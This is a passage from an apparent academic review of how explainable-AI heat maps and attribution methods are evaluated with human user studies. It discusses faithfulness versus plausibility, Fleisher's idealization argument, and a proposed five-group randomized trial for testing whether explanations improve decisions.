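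The paper's user study had 43 participants. For each image, they saw a heat map and a version of the picture with everything hidden except the most important area, then answered "What is this object?" They were right 89.7 per cent of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7 per cent with GradCAM, whose automatic scores were much worse. The paper calls this task forward simulation, a term that usually means predicting a model's output, but participants did not have to do that.

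Recognizing the object can even conflict with understanding the model. A faithful heat map of the husky classifier would leave only the snow visible, so nobody could name the animal from it, while an unfaithful one that left the animal visible would get a perfect score. The test therefore gives a method a lower score for revealing the kind of fault people most need to know about.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also showed people the whole picture, its correct label and four heat maps, and asked which heat map gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. People chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1 per cent of trials. They had no information about how the classifier worked, so they could judge accuracy only by how well a heat map covered the object. Their choices therefore measure how plausible the heat maps looked, and better automatic scores don't show that people understood the classifier.

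Showing people only the highlighted area may be a better test of what a heat map adds than showing the whole picture. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, point out that people can usually classify a fully visible picture without help. In their experiments, people easily classified the areas that GradCAM selected from indoor scenes and landscapes but had trouble with those it selected from pictures of objects. For XRAI, another attribution method, the results were reversed. An image classifier given the same areas largely agreed with the people about which were easy. The experiments show that a method's interpretability depends on the pictures, but they too measure what people can recognize in an area, not what they know about the classifier.

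*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing comprehension. Its method makes a separate heat map for each named part of an object, such as "yellow beak", to try to show what the classifier recognized as well as where. It had better insertion and deletion scores than eight other methods on all three classifiers tested on ImageNet, but led the next best by only about one point out of 100.

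In the user study, 58 people saw a picture with one part highlighted and tried to find the matching concept among five candidates. They succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5 and 34.3 per cent for two other concept-based methods. These rates are somewhat generous because people could choose up to three candidates. The task tests whether people can tell which concept a highlight refers to, which matters for comprehensibility. Participants did not have to predict how the classifier would respond to a changed image, such as one with a different beak colour, and no group used an ordinary heat map. A language model also supplies the concept names, so a name may not match what the classifier responds to, as with the "sports" variable that also encoded gender.

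### Whether a simpler account can explain more

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that a less accurate account of a model may teach readers more than a complete one they can't use. Critics object that an explanation which works differently from the model is only a rationalization. Fleisher replies that scientific models misrepresent their subjects too. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why pressure rises with temperature.

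Colin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between how complete an explanation is and how easily people understand it. A small calculation shows how simplifying can pay off. Suppose a model answers yes or no, an explanation agrees with it in a share $F$ of cases, and people apply the explanation correctly in a share $C$. If the two kinds of error are independent, people predict the model correctly with probability

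$$FC + (1 - F)(1 - C)$$

The last term covers cases where the two errors cancel out. If a rule is right 90 per cent of the time and people apply it correctly 95 per cent of the time, they reach the right answer 86 per cent of the time. With a perfect description that they apply correctly only 60 per cent of the time, they reach it 60 per cent of the time.

The weakness of this argument is that an average doesn't show where the errors are. The law students in the bail study who saw rules that left out race could probably have predicted most of the model's decisions, but most of them approved a model that used race. A chemist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it fails at high pressure, but the students had not been warned where the rules failed, and the rules left out what they wanted to know.

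Fleisher's argument is therefore strongest when the simplification omits something the reader doesn't need and the reader is told about the omission. This version of the argument is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view of faithfulness. An explanation can be much simpler than the model and still count as faithful if it predicts the effects of stated changes to within a stated tolerance. The bail rules would fail this test for any change to race alone. Fleisher gives a good reason not to demand complete accuracy, but how far an explanation may depart from the model still depends on what its reader wants to find out.

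### A trial that could find the cause

Attributions may fail to improve decisions for at least three reasons. The scores may be wrong, people may misunderstand them, or knowledge of the model may not help with the decision. The audit can't distinguish between these causes because it compared explanations only with each other and with giving no explanation.

A better trial would start with a model whose workings the researchers already know, for example because they planted a shortcut in its training data and confirmed that the model uses it. They would then randomly assign people to five groups. The first would get only the model's output. The second would get a placebo, an attribution chart for a different case. The third would get the attribution under test, and the fourth a correct attribution in the same format. The fifth would get the relevant fact in plain words, such as "this classifier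 calls any animal on snow a wolf".

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Even the plain statement doesn't improve decisions | The task is unsuitable, because knowing how the model works doesn't help |
| The plain statement helps but the correct attribution doesn't | People misread the attribution, or it lacks the information they need |
| The correct attribution helps but the tested one doesn't | The tested attribution is not faithful enough |
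| The tested attribution helps no more than the placebo | Any benefit comes from something other than information about the model |

The second row covers two problems, and a short reading test could separate them. The test would include questions about what the scores show and, as in the credit study, some that readers can't answer from the scores. If people pass but still decide badly, a clearer chart won't help and they need a different kind of explanation.

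Each existing experiment has part of this design. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues both included heat maps made without the classifier, which serve as a placebo. Neither included a plain statement of what the classifier relied on. Such a statement would have been easy to write for the huskies, but nobody knew this for the foxes, so the cause of that failure is unresolved. The audit could have included correct attributions, since half of its models were logistic regressions, for which exact marginal Shapley values of the log odds are easy to calculate.

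Researchers should also report separately how often people follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. This would show whether an attribution helps people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones or only makes them follow the model more often. Confidence should likewise be reported separately for right and wrong decisions, since an increase is harmful mainly when the decision is wrong.

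The trial would have to be fairly large. The audit had about 415 reviews for each version, too few for any of its eight comparisons to reliably detect an odds ratio of 1.3 for accuracy. An improvement of that size would raise accuracy from 75 to about 80 per cent, which would matter a great deal to a bank or a hospital. Judging by the audit's standard errors, a trial would need roughly four times as many reviews to have a good chance of detecting it, or about 1,700 per group and 8,500 in all.
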